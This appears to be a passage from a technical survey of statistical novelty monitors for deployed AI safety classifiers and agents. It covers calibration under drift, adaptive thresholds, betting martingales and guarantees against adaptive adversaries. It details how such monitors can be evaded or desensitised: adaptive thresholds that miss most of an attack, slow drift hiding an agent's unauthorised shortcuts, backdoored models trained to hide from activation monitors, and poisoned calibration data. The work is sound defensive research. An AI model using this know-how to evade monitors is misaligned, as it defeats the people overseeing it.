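An operator rarely knows the exact weights, so they are usually estimated by training a classifier to tell old traffic from new and converting its odds into weights. This is easy for a feature like length, but it can fail on activations. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried it on four safety classifiers with internal vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers and 300 calibration examples. For three of the four, old and new examples were perfectly separable, so every calibration example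 got the lowest weight that the method allowed. These equal weights had the same effect as no weights, but the effective sample size was 300 out of 300 and so did not reveal the failure.

After a switch to jailbreak prompts, prediction sets for a classifier called Llama Guard contained the correct label only 55.5% of the time, against a target of 90%. Reducing the vectors to 32 directions raised this to 88.5%, but with 128 directions the weights collapsed again. Some of the separability may be due to overfitting. When Leong randomly split one model's old data into groups of 300 and 200 examples, the classifier trained to separate them had 94% accuracy on its training examples but an AUROC of only 0.53 on fresh examples.

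Weighting is also a problem for a novelty monitor because the weights should reflect how new benign traffic differs from old benign traffic, but an operator usually has only unlabelled new traffic. In Leong's test, all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. A novelty monitor that adapted its weights to such a change would learn to treat harmful prompts as normal.

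If $x$ is the activation itself, the most novel runs never trigger an alarm, even with perfect weights. A run from a region that old traffic almost never reached has a very large weight $w(x)$, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its p-value, so the p-value is close to 1. This follows from the guarantee, because old runs contain almost no information about which scores are normal in that region. An operator should therefore base the weights on coarse features such as length, language or product, and use the activations only in the novelty score.

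### Giving recent runs more weight

An operator who can't estimate density ratios can still give recent calibration runs more weight than old ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* bounds the cost of any remaining mismatch, provided that the operator fixes the weights in advance, between 0 and 1, and gives the new run a weight of 1. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, write the bound in terms of false alarms:

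$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, \mathrm{TV}(S, S^{i})}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

Here $S$ is the sequence of calibration and new scores, and $S^i$ is the same sequence with the new score and the $i$-th calibration score swapped. If traffic changes slowly, swapping today's run with yesterday's barely changes the probabilities, so yesterday's run adds little to the bound even with a high weight. If the runs are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the bound is exactly $\alpha$ whatever the weights, a protection that methods using badly estimated density ratios lack.

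A natural choice is to give a run from $a$ runs ago a weight of $\rho^{a}$, with $\rho$ slightly below 1. For independent runs, the bound then depends on how the benign distribution changes. If it moves by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation with each run, the false-alarm rate rises by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. If it changed abruptly $k$ runs ago and has been stable since, the rate rises by at most $\rho^k$. The table assumes a long history and a drift of $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ per run, which could change traffic completely over 100,000 runs.

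| $\rho$ | Smallest possible p-value | Largest increase from drift | Runs needed after an abrupt change to limit the increase to 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.2 points | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 2 points | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 20 points | 46,050 |

A strict target $\alpha$ requires a long memory, because the smallest possible p-value is $1-\rho$ and the operator must choose $1-\rho \le \alpha$. But a long memory keeps outdated runs in use, and the drift term is then at least $2\varepsilon/\alpha$. To keep this term no larger than the target, the drift per run, $\varepsilon$, must be at most $\alpha^2/2$, which is 0.00005 for a 1% target and 0.0000005 for a 0.1% target.

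The method worked fairly well on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. With a 10% error target, the error rate was 14.8% for ordinary conformal intervals and 11.0% for intervals weighted with $\rho = 0.99$. When the researchers shuffled the dates, which makes the data exchangeable, both rates were close to 10%.

To use this method, an operator needs a steady supply of recent runs that people have checked, and has to judge how fast benign traffic can drift.

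### Comparing like with like

Group-wise calibration ranks a new run only among calibration runs from its own group:

$$p_g = \frac{1 + \#\{i \text{ in group } g : s_i \ge s\}}{n_g + 1},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of calibration runs in group $g$. If the new run is exchangeable with them, the false-alarm rate within the group is at most $\alpha$. This also protects against changes in the mix. If long runs go from 10% to 50% of benign traffic, the bound still holds for long runs and for short ones, so it holds overall, and the operator does not need to estimate any density ratio. The price, as with languages, is enough calibration data for every group.

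Some features, such as length, have no natural boundaries. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, replace groups with a weight $H$ that fades as runs become less similar:

$$p = \frac{\xi\, H(x, \tilde x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s} H(x_i, \tilde x)}{H(x, \tilde x) + \sum_{i} H(x_i, \tilde x)}.$$

The point $\tilde x$ is a random draw from the neighbourhood of the new run's features $x$, and $\xi$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Centring the weights on $\tilde x$ instead of $x$ keeps the p-value valid on average over all benign runs. If the mix of features changes, the false-alarm rate can exceed $\alpha$, but the excess shrinks as the neighbourhood gets smaller, as long as the change varies smoothly with $x$. An exact guarantee for each value of $x$ is impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

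Small neighbourhoods require a lot of data. With $d$ features and neighbourhoods of width $h$, roughly $n h^d$ of the $n$ calibration runs are useful. If each feature ranges over one unit and $h = 0.1$, a neighbourhood contains about 1,000 of 10,000 runs with one feature, but only about 10 with three.

Localising on the activation itself would prevent a novelty alarm from detecting novelty. A novel run has no calibration runs nearby, so both sums are almost zero and the p-value is roughly $\xi$. At a 1% target, the monitor would flag only about 1% of novel runs, at random.

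### Moving the threshold after each run

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumptions about how the data change. They replace the fixed target with a level $\alpha_t$ that moves after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the method made an error at step $t$ and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. An error lowers the level, which makes the next error less likely, and every step without an error raises it slightly. For any sequence of data and any number of steps $T$,

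$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The proof starts by showing that the level stays between $-\gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$, because the method can't make an error when the level is below 0 and always makes one when it is above 1, and each update then moves the level back. The level's net change is $\gamma$ times the sum of all the $\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t$, so that sum is also bounded.

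Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. Forecasts with a fixed level failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level kept the error rate near its 10% target. A forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was wrong, but a novelty monitor without labels only has a record of its own alarms. If the operator counts every alarm as an error, the theorem still holds, but it then means that the share of runs with an alarm approaches $\alpha$ whatever the traffic contains.

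An adaptive monitor has a target alarm rate of 1%, a starting level of 0.01, a step size of 0.005, and 999 calibration runs, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If every run from now on is an attack and scores above all the calibration runs, a fixed threshold would flag every one. The adaptive monitor flags the first two, which lowers the level to 0.0001, too low for any run to trigger an alarm. Each run without an alarm raises the level by 0.00005, so the next alarm comes at run 21. After that, exactly one run in 100 triggers an alarm, so the monitor misses 99% of the attack while its alarm frequency is the same as on an ordinary day.

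The alarm frequency is therefore no longer evidence, though a sharp drop in the level still shows that scores have risen. Martinez Gil and colleagues' adaptive method raises a similar concern. It learns weights that make p-values look evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be on normal data. If it learns these weights from unreviewed traffic, it can make the p-values look normal even when the traffic is abnormal.

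Reviewing the alarms solves much of this problem. Suppose a person checks each alarm and the operator sets $\mathrm{err}_t = 1$ only for false ones. The level still can't drop below $-\gamma$, which gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t \le \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With the same settings, the number of false alarms in $T$ runs is at most 1% of $T$ plus three, again for any traffic. Real attacks no longer lower the level, and nobody has to review runs that raised no alarm. But the reviewers have to recognise harm, because each harmful run they mistake for a false alarm makes the monitor less sensitive to the next harmful run.

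### Betting against exchangeability

Over a stream of runs, a conformal test martingale collects evidence that the traffic is no longer exchangeable. According to *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019), all known methods for testing exchangeability as data arrive are based on such martingales.

The idea is easiest to explain as gambling. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on each new p-value. The betting function $f$ sets the payoffs. It can be any nonnegative function with an area of 1 between 0 and 1, and the gambler may change it between bets on the basis of past p-values. With the same $f$ throughout, the wealth after $t$ runs is

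$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(p_i), \qquad \int_0^1 f(u)\,du = 1.$$

If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the gambler can't expect to gain anything. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever getting rich:

$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

An operator who alerts when the wealth reaches 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream.

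The bet $f(p) = 0.5\,p^{-0.5}$ increases the wealth when a p-value is below 0.25 and reduces it when the p-value is above 0.25. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, so five in a row raise it from 1 to 3,125, past the threshold of 1,000. On normal traffic, the wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per run. After 1,000 normal runs it is around $10^{-84}$, and reaching the threshold then takes about 125 p-values of 0.01 instead of five.

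Restarting the bet avoids this delay. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, one of the versions that Vovk reviews, imagines a new gambler starting at every step and raises an alarm when their combined wealth reaches $c$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \frac{M_t}{M_i} \ge c.$$

Its guarantee is weaker because it only ensures that the average time until the first false alarm is at least $c$ runs, so false alarms will come eventually. An operator with a fixed horizon, such as a million runs, can also find a suitable threshold by simulation. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) explains that the wealth has the same distribution for all exchangeable data, so the simulation can use random numbers in place of the p-values.

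All this requires independent p-values, and those from one fixed calibration set are not independent. Suppose there is one calibration run and then two benign runs. Each benign run has probability 1/2 of scoring above the calibration run. If these two events were independent, both would happen with probability 1/4. The actual probability is 1/3, because both happen whenever the calibration run has the lowest of the three scores. Given the calibration set, the p-values are independent, as Bates and colleagues note, but they are usually not evenly spread. A gambler who adapts the bets to past p-values can eventually exploit even a slight imbalance and build up large winnings on harmless traffic.

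The standard solution is to rank each new score among all the earlier ones. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) gives the formula as

$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i < t : s_i > s_t\} + U_t\, \#\{i \le t : s_i = s_t\}}{t},$$

where $U_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) states the key property, that these p-values are independent and evenly spread if the data are exchangeable. In a shuffled deck, learning that the tenth card is the highest so far tells you nothing about the order of the first nine.

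The drawback is that every run, including harmful ones, joins the comparison. Another option is to keep the calibration set fixed and use Bates and colleagues' calibration-conditional p-values, with a betting function that assigns larger values to smaller p-values. If those p-values are valid with 95% confidence, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $1/c$ plus 5%.

*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) points out that a conformal martingale is valid relative to the history of its p-values. The guarantee may therefore fail if an operator uses other data, such as raw logs, to choose when to read the martingale's wealth and multiply it by another monitor's evidence.

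### Tests for change in practice

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines betting with reweighting. It runs two martingales side by side, one on a nearest-neighbour score of a model's inputs and the other on the model's prediction errors. When the input martingale passes a preset level, the system starts estimating density ratios and uses them to reweight the p-values for the errors. It raises an alarm only if the errors still look unusual.

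In a test with increasingly bright images, a standard martingale quickly raised an unnecessary alarm at the mildest level, when more than half the images were unaltered. WATCH raised one only at the strongest level, when 30% were unaltered. Prinster and colleagues also compared WATCH with a method that tracks the error rate directly. They measured how many observations each method needed to detect a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

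| Data | WATCH | Tracking the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Standard martingales were about as fast as WATCH here, so the weights don't explain WATCH's advantage over error tracking. Betting alone doesn't explain it either, because the error-tracking method also uses betting.

In the weighted theory, independence requires a condition that the first four versions of the paper omitted: each new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. The fifth version adds this condition and gives a counterexample with three observations. To save computation, WATCH stops adding runs to its comparison set once it starts adapting, which brings back the problem of a shared calibration set.

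For a novelty monitor, the most important feature of WATCH is that it uses a nearest-neighbour score on inputs to determine when to adapt, and true labels to determine when to raise an alarm. An operator without labels has only the input score, which WATCH uses to make the system more tolerant.

Another approach is to compare a whole batch of new runs with a batch of trusted ones, which is called a two-sample test. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a measure of similarity $k$ between two activations:

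$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{new}, \text{new}) + \overline{k}(\text{trusted}, \text{trusted}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{new}, \text{trusted}).$$

Each bar stands for an average over pairs of different runs. The result is large if runs resemble others from their own batch more than runs from the other batch. To calibrate it, the operator pools the batches, reshuffles the runs many times, and ranks the original result among the shuffled ones. If all the runs are exchangeable, the false-alarm rate per batch is at most $\alpha$, by the same rank argument as before.

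*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) applies a more flexible test of this kind to a language model's hidden states (its activations). It was motivated by evidence that attackers can get past even the strongest monitors of single requests by trying many variations. The test needs only an attack-free reference, and it detected a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3 significantly better than standard two-sample tests did. It also identifies the features that differ, which a reviewer can examine first. These jailbreaks formed two nearly unrelated groups, direct requests and requests wrapped in elaborate scaffolding, and harmless prompts divided the same way.

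The main detector in Leong's study compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Leong tested it on 800 simulated streams that switched from harmless prompts to one of five kinds of mostly harmful prompts. The detector raised an alarm in every stream, but Leong counted only 86.8% as successes, because in the rest it had also raised an alarm before the change or in a matching stream with no change. With the 100-score window, successful detections took 39.7 prompts on average. False-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5% per stream, depending on the classifier. In a smaller experiment, a maximum mean discrepancy test on the classifiers' internal vectors detected all 120 changes as soon as it had 100 new prompts.

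These changes were easy to detect because the whole stream switched at once. In a simulation where new prompts were mixed in at a constant rate, the score detector reached 80% detection only when about 20% of prompts were of the new kind. A detector that adds up small deviations over time needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Neither is likely to help if one request in 100,000 is harmful, so batch tests are better suited to detecting a concentrated campaign than a rare failure.

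When Leong replaced uniform harmless traffic with a mixture that included conversations, code and creative writing, the score detector's false-alarm rate also rose, from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. A betting detector had false-alarm rates of at most 1% on uniform traffic, but Leong does not claim Ville's guarantee for it because it reused one frozen reference set. It was also much less sensitive for some classifiers. When Leong gradually mixed in 20% new prompts, the betting detector detected the change in 13% of Llama Guard streams, compared with 97% for the score detector.

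### Harmless drift and harmful drift

If activations change in exactly the same way in two services, a monitor that reads only activations raises the same alarms in both, even if the change is harmless in one and harmful in the other. For example, over a year, users of one service might gradually take up a harmless new feature while an agent in the other gradually starts taking unauthorised shortcuts. A monitor that adapts to the drift in the first service would also accept the drift in the second.

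The alarm rate can stay almost constant while the threshold adapts to a large change in traffic. Suppose novelty scores follow a bell curve and their average rises by 0.05 standard deviations a week. The operator resets the threshold every week to the top 1% of the previous week's scores. About 1.1% of runs trigger an alarm each week, so nothing seems wrong. After 60 weeks the average has risen by three standard deviations, and the original threshold would have flagged 75% of runs.

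Several methods recalibrate on recent data, which is risky if nobody checks that data. Leong recommends a rolling reference window for long deployments, because benign drift would otherwise cause alarms. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) also calibrates on the most recent scores, since old ones become outdated. That is sensible for forecasts, where the truth arrives later and exposes mistakes. In a novelty monitor, undetected failures can enter the reference data and make similar failures look normal later.

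Adding only runs that raised no alarm to the calibration data still lets in slow drift, which raises few alarms. This selection also disturbs the false-alarm rate. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured the effect on false alarms in a monitor that checks predictions of how long a jet engine will last. The monitor compares each prediction with recent ones it accepted. After a rejection, the comparison data are out of date, so the next prediction is more likely to fail too. A threshold that should have flagged 5% of normal readings flagged 14%.

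They corrected this by calibrating the whole process. They ran the monitor, with all its updates, on the complete histories of $m$ healthy engines and chose the smallest threshold multiplier $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \tilde L_i(\lambda)}{m + 1} \le \rho,$$

where $\tilde L_i(\lambda)$ is the largest share of engine $i$'s readings that the monitor flags at $\lambda$ or any higher setting. The expected share of flagged readings for a new healthy engine is then at most $\rho$, if whole engine histories are exchangeable. With a 5% target, the measured share was 2.7%. An operator could calibrate a self-updating novelty monitor in the same way, using complete histories of separate customers, for example. A 5% target needs at least 19 of them, and somebody has to establish that all of them were harmless.

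Arunkumar and colleagues also knew that an engine's remaining life can't increase and falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. Predictions that break this rule are suspect even if they change slowly. A language model's operator has no comparable rule for how activations may change when an assistant behaves well.

An operator can at least detect slow change by keeping a frozen copy of the original reference set and threshold alongside the adaptive ones. In the 60-week example, the growing gap between the frozen and adaptive alarm rates would show that something had changed, but a person would have to look at the runs to tell whether the change was harmful.

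That review should include runs that raised no alarm. If 1% of runs have become harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful run. If the share is one in 100,000, the same chance requires about 300,000 runs, so reviewers also need to target cases where failures seem likely. Ordinary error rates are no longer valid when reviewers choose cases as they go and stop once the results look convincing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses betting to keep error rates valid for such audits, which often involve only 10 to 50 cases. Its bets are on judged outputs, so they can provide evidence about harm that activations alone cannot.

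## What remains under adaptive adversaries

An adaptive adversary knows the monitor and chooses inputs to evade it. Most of the harmful runs in earlier sections came from benchmarks whose makers weren't trying to evade a particular novelty score. Against an adaptive adversary, the operator can still say nearly as much about false alarms, but much less about detection.

### What the bound still covers

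The rank proof involves only a new benign run and the calibration runs, not attackers' inputs. A monitor with a fixed threshold therefore keeps its bound on false alarms even if attackers know the reference set, $k$ and the threshold, as long as they don't alter the calibration data or the benign traffic.

Attackers can still affect benign traffic indirectly. Someone who plants instructions in a web page changes what every agent reads there, including agents that ignore the instructions and finish their tasks properly. Those runs are benign, but the calibration set may contain nothing like them. If a monitor keeps updating its comparison data, attackers' runs can also move the threshold for everyone.

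Detection has no such protection, because a detection rate is an average over some distribution of harmful runs, and an attacker chooses that distribution. Suppose a monitor catches 9,990 of the 10,000 harmful prompts in a benchmark. If an attacker knows one of the ten it misses and uses only that prompt, the detection rate is zero. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about classifiers, since an adversary can repeat any single error.

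No novelty score can give a distribution-free lower bound on the detection rate, because the total variation inequality implies that a monitor flags harmful runs no more often than benign ones if their activations have the same distribution. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves more generally that any learning guarantee for novelty detection needs conditions on the distributions involved.

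An operator can guarantee every harmful run a small chance of review by picking some runs at random. Suppose half of a 1% false-alarm budget goes to the novelty score and half to random review, with draws that nobody can predict. Every harmful run then has at least a 0.5% chance of review, wherever its activation lies. This offers little protection against a single harmful run, but an attacker who needs 1,000 of them has a 99.3% chance of having at least one reviewed, though the reviewer must still recognise it as harmful.

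### What informed tests have found

Papernot and McDaniel tested Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, their detector based on neighbours' labels, against an informed attacker and found that the images that fooled it were often ambiguous to people too. A stronger evaluation, Sitawarin and Wagner's *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019), found that the detector's credibility score could not expose their attacks without significantly reducing accuracy on ordinary images. Bailey and colleagues (2024) found that attackers can evade monitors that read language models' activations, including novelty detectors.

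Later defences have achieved better results, but usually against attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, trained the network on attacked images and added attacked images to the neighbour search. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 0.06% to about 50%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.8% to 78.4%. The attack in that test targeted only the network, not the neighbour search, so the 50% may not hold against an attacker who knows the whole defence.

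A defence from April 2026 avoids activations altogether. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a new input depends on the same parts of the model as trusted examples do. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights. For each copy, they record the loss on the new input, which measures how badly the copy predicts the original model's answer, and the losses on the trusted examples. If two inputs rely on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together from copy to copy. The basic score is the average correlation with $n$ trusted examples,

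$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}(\ell_x, \ell_i),$$

where $\ell_x$ is the list of losses for the new input and $\ell_i$ the list for trusted example $i$. A low average counts as anomalous.

The test used versions of Gemma 2 2B with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The table gives the AUROC for telling triggered runs from ordinary ones. TED is a detector based on the ranks of an input's neighbours across layers.

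| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, rescaled activations | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fact the model must infer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A phrase, in a model trained to hide from activation monitors | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The model in the last row had learned to evade only a set of Mahalanobis detectors, and the main experiments did not include an attack on functional attribution itself. The perfect score shows that functional attribution doesn't share those detectors' weakness, but an attack designed against it might still succeed.

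Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer a reason to expect some robustness. A hidden mechanism that leaves normal behaviour intact should mostly use directions in weight space that barely affect the model's behaviour on the trusted examples. In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, it took 208 directions to account for 90% of the sensitivity of ordinary inputs and 1,605 to do the same for backdoored inputs. But the argument doesn't cover a harmful behaviour that reuses the normal machinery, and nobody has checked the pattern in large models.

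The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, so handling a million requests a day would require about 140 high-end processors running continuously. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor with a low threshold as a first stage and their method as a second. This avoids most of the computation, but an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. Also sending a random sample of the unflagged runs to the second stage would partly fix this.

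### How far an activation has to move

A different kind of result holds for every attacker, informed or not, as long as the attacker can move the activation only a limited distance. It follows from a simple property of the novelty score. For any two activations $z$ and $z'$,

$$|r_k(z) - r_k(z')| \le \lVert z - z' \rVert.$$

To prove this, let $\delta$ be the distance between $z$ and $z'$. At least $k$ stored activations lie within $r_k(z)$ of $z$. By the triangle inequality, each of them lies within $r_k(z) + \delta$ of $z'$, so $r_k(z') \le r_k(z) + \delta$. Swapping $z$ and $z'$ gives $r_k(z) \le r_k(z') + \delta$.

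Let $t$ be the alarm threshold. If a harmful run scores above $t + \delta$, moving its activation by at most $\delta$ cannot stop the alarm. In the toy example, X scores 5 and the threshold is 2.24, so an attacker would have to move X by at least 2.76. Given a sample of harmful runs, the operator can compute the share that score above $t + \delta$. This share is a lower limit on the detection rate for that sample when the attacker can move each activation by at most $\delta$.

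The certificate (a proof that no allowed change alters the result) depends on the margin above the threshold, which can be tiny in high dimensions. In the standard normal example with 4,096 coordinates and a harmful shift of 20, the ideal distance monitor catches up to 97% of harmful runs that don't react to it. But a typical harmful run exceeds the threshold by only about 1.4, compared with a distance of about 90 between benign runs. The monitor therefore certifies almost nothing about harmful runs that react to it.

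Attackers also change inputs, not activations. Suppose the network moves activations by at most $L$ times the change in the input, a property called being $L$-Lipschitz. The certificate then covers input changes of up to

$$\frac{r_k(z) - t}{L}.$$

The provable value of $L$ is often very large. If each of 30 layers can at most double a difference, the easy bound for the whole network is $2^{30}$, or about a billion, so a margin of 1.4 certifies only changes of up to about a billionth. Real networks don't stretch every difference that much, but the loose bound is only part of the problem. Papernot and McDaniel attribute the success of small malicious changes to layers that magnify them one after another, and Wang, Chen and Hero found that neighbour-based classification of attacked images got much worse in deeper layers. Whitening can magnify changes further. If benign activations have a standard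 deviation of 0.01 in some direction, whitening stretches movements in that direction a hundredfold.

It isn't clear what counts as a small change to text. Replacing one word can reverse a request or leave its meaning unchanged, and either kind of replacement may move the activation a long way. An operator could define a list of allowed edits and check every combination, but a 20-word request with five alternatives for each word has about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ versions.

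Designers can keep $L$ small by constraining the network during training. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses such networks to bound how far the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction sets can fall under attack, for all sizes of attack at once. An operator monitoring someone else's large language model usually can't impose that constraint.

### Robust conformal prediction

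The same property can protect benign users whose inputs an attacker alters slightly. An altered input is no longer exchangeable with clean calibration data, so the ordinary guarantee fails. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that imperceptible changes to images can drastically reduce how often prediction sets contain the true label. In a novelty monitor, the equivalent failure is more false alarms.

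Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by allowing for the worst permitted change. If an attacker can move a benign activation by at most $\delta$, the operator raises the threshold from $t$ to $t + \delta$. An altered benign run that triggers an alarm must then have scored above $t$ before the change, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$ by the rank proof. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) makes the same argument for prediction sets. The ordinary set covers the clean input with the required probability, and the robust set covers the altered input whenever the ordinary set covers the clean one.

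The higher threshold makes harmful runs harder to detect. If an attacker can also move a harmful run by $\delta$, the run is certain to trigger an alarm only if its clean score is above $t + 2\delta$. In the toy example with $\delta = 1$, that means a score above 4.24. X is still certain to trigger an alarm, but a run that scores 4 no longer is.

Most of the research concerns how to get a useful $\delta$ for ordinary networks. Randomised smoothing, a common approach, adds random noise to the input and uses the score's behaviour over many noisy copies, which can't change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Each copy normally needs its own pass through the network. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* uses a single noisy copy because it certifies the conformal procedure as a whole instead of each score. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also reviews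 a less demanding kind of guarantee that covers most changes within the permitted range but not the worst one. That is reasonable for accidental noise, but an informed attacker will look for the changes it doesn't cover.

The main advantage of these guarantees over the defences in the table is that they hold however clever the attacker is, provided the attacker stays within the permitted range. Someone who writes a harmful request from scratch has no reason to stay within that range.

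### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues drop the limit on changes. Their method can abstain from classifying some inputs, and they prove that it makes few mistakes on the rest, whatever the test inputs are.

The learner starts with $n$ labelled examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and trains a classifier $h$ that fits them perfectly. Then $n$ test examples arrive from the same distribution. An adversary who knows the examples, the classifier and the algorithm can replace any number of the test examples with anything it likes. The learner then sees the whole altered batch, without labels, and decides where to abstain.

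The method looks for a rival classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test examples. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch. The true labelling rule also fits the training examples, so it is a possible rival, and the search would not stop while $h$ was still wrong on more than $\epsilon$ of the batch. The method never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on ordinary test examples, which come from the same distribution.

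With probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ now stands for a small failure probability, two rates are both at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

One is the share of the altered batch that the method misclassifies, and the other is the share of the original batch on which it would abstain. The number $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of rules that the learner considers, which is the largest number of points that those rules can label in every possible way.

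Examining the whole batch together is essential. In an experiment with handwritten letters, half of the test letters were chosen to fool the classifier. A leading method that judged each letter separately got all of these wrong, because each one looked normal by itself. A simple version of the batch method kept both kinds of error low by detecting clusters in the test set that had no counterpart in the training data.

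The assumptions are demanding for a monitor:

- The true rule that separates harmful from benign runs belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, and doesn't change between training and use.
- The training examples are independent and correctly labelled.
- The operator can wait for a whole batch before deciding.

Trusted runs alone can serve as training data, all labeled "benign", and Goldwasser and colleagues mention this as a useful case. But the bound is discouraging for linear rules on activations with 4,096 coordinates, which have a VC dimension of 4,097. With a million trusted runs, $\epsilon^*$ is about 41%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 2.6 billion runs. A better algorithm couldn't help much, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes the sum of the two rates can't shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$. If the best rule in the class is wrong 1% of the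 time, no method can guarantee both rates below about 3.5%.

The guarantee is also weak when harm is rare, because the theorem limits missed harmful runs as a share of the whole batch, not of the harmful runs. If $\epsilon^*$ were 1% and a million requests contained ten harmful ones, the theorem would allow 10,000 misses, so a monitor that caught none of the ten would satisfy it. The theorem therefore gives a real guarantee against an attacker who floods a service, but none against one who sends a handful of requests.

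### Harmless inputs that trigger alarms

An attacker can also send unusual but harmless inputs to use up reviewers' time. The false-alarm bound doesn't cover these inputs, because the attacker chose them, but it still covers the rest. The alarm rate on an altered batch is therefore at most the rate on the original batch plus the share of inputs that the attacker changed, as Goldwasser and colleagues show for abstentions.

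That limit can still be far too high. If an attacker controls 50,000 of a million daily requests and the monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate, alarms could rise from about 10,000 a day to about 60,000. If reviewers can check 10,000 of them, chosen at random, they would see about one in six of the alarms that matter. Grouping similar alarms and limiting the reviews any one account can trigger would help. Raising the threshold until the queue is manageable would help the attacker by making the monitor less sensitive.

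### When the calibration data are not clean

So far the calibration runs have been benign. In practice, people may have missed some harmful ones, or an attacker may have added some. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out the effect on false alarms. With $n_0$ benign and $n_1$ harmful runs in the calibration set,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0 + 1}\,(1 - \alpha - F),$$

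where $F$ is the expected share of the harmful calibration runs that score at or below the threshold. Only about a share $\alpha$ of all the scores can lie above the threshold, so each harmful run up there takes a place that a benign run would otherwise have had. If harmful runs tend to score high, false alarms become rarer than the target.

Bashari and colleagues warn that the opposite can happen if an adversary supplies low-scoring runs. Under the formula, the damage is small as long as the attacker can only add runs. In the worst case $F = 1$, and the bound becomes $\alpha(n+1)/(n_0+1)$, where $n = n_0 + n_1$. With 949 benign and 50 harmful runs, the bound for a 1% target is 1.05%. This bound holds even if the attacker chooses the added runs after seeing the benign ones, because no added score can lower the threshold more than a very low one. Removing benign runs is far more dangerous,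 since an attacker who deletes the highest scores can lower the threshold a lot.

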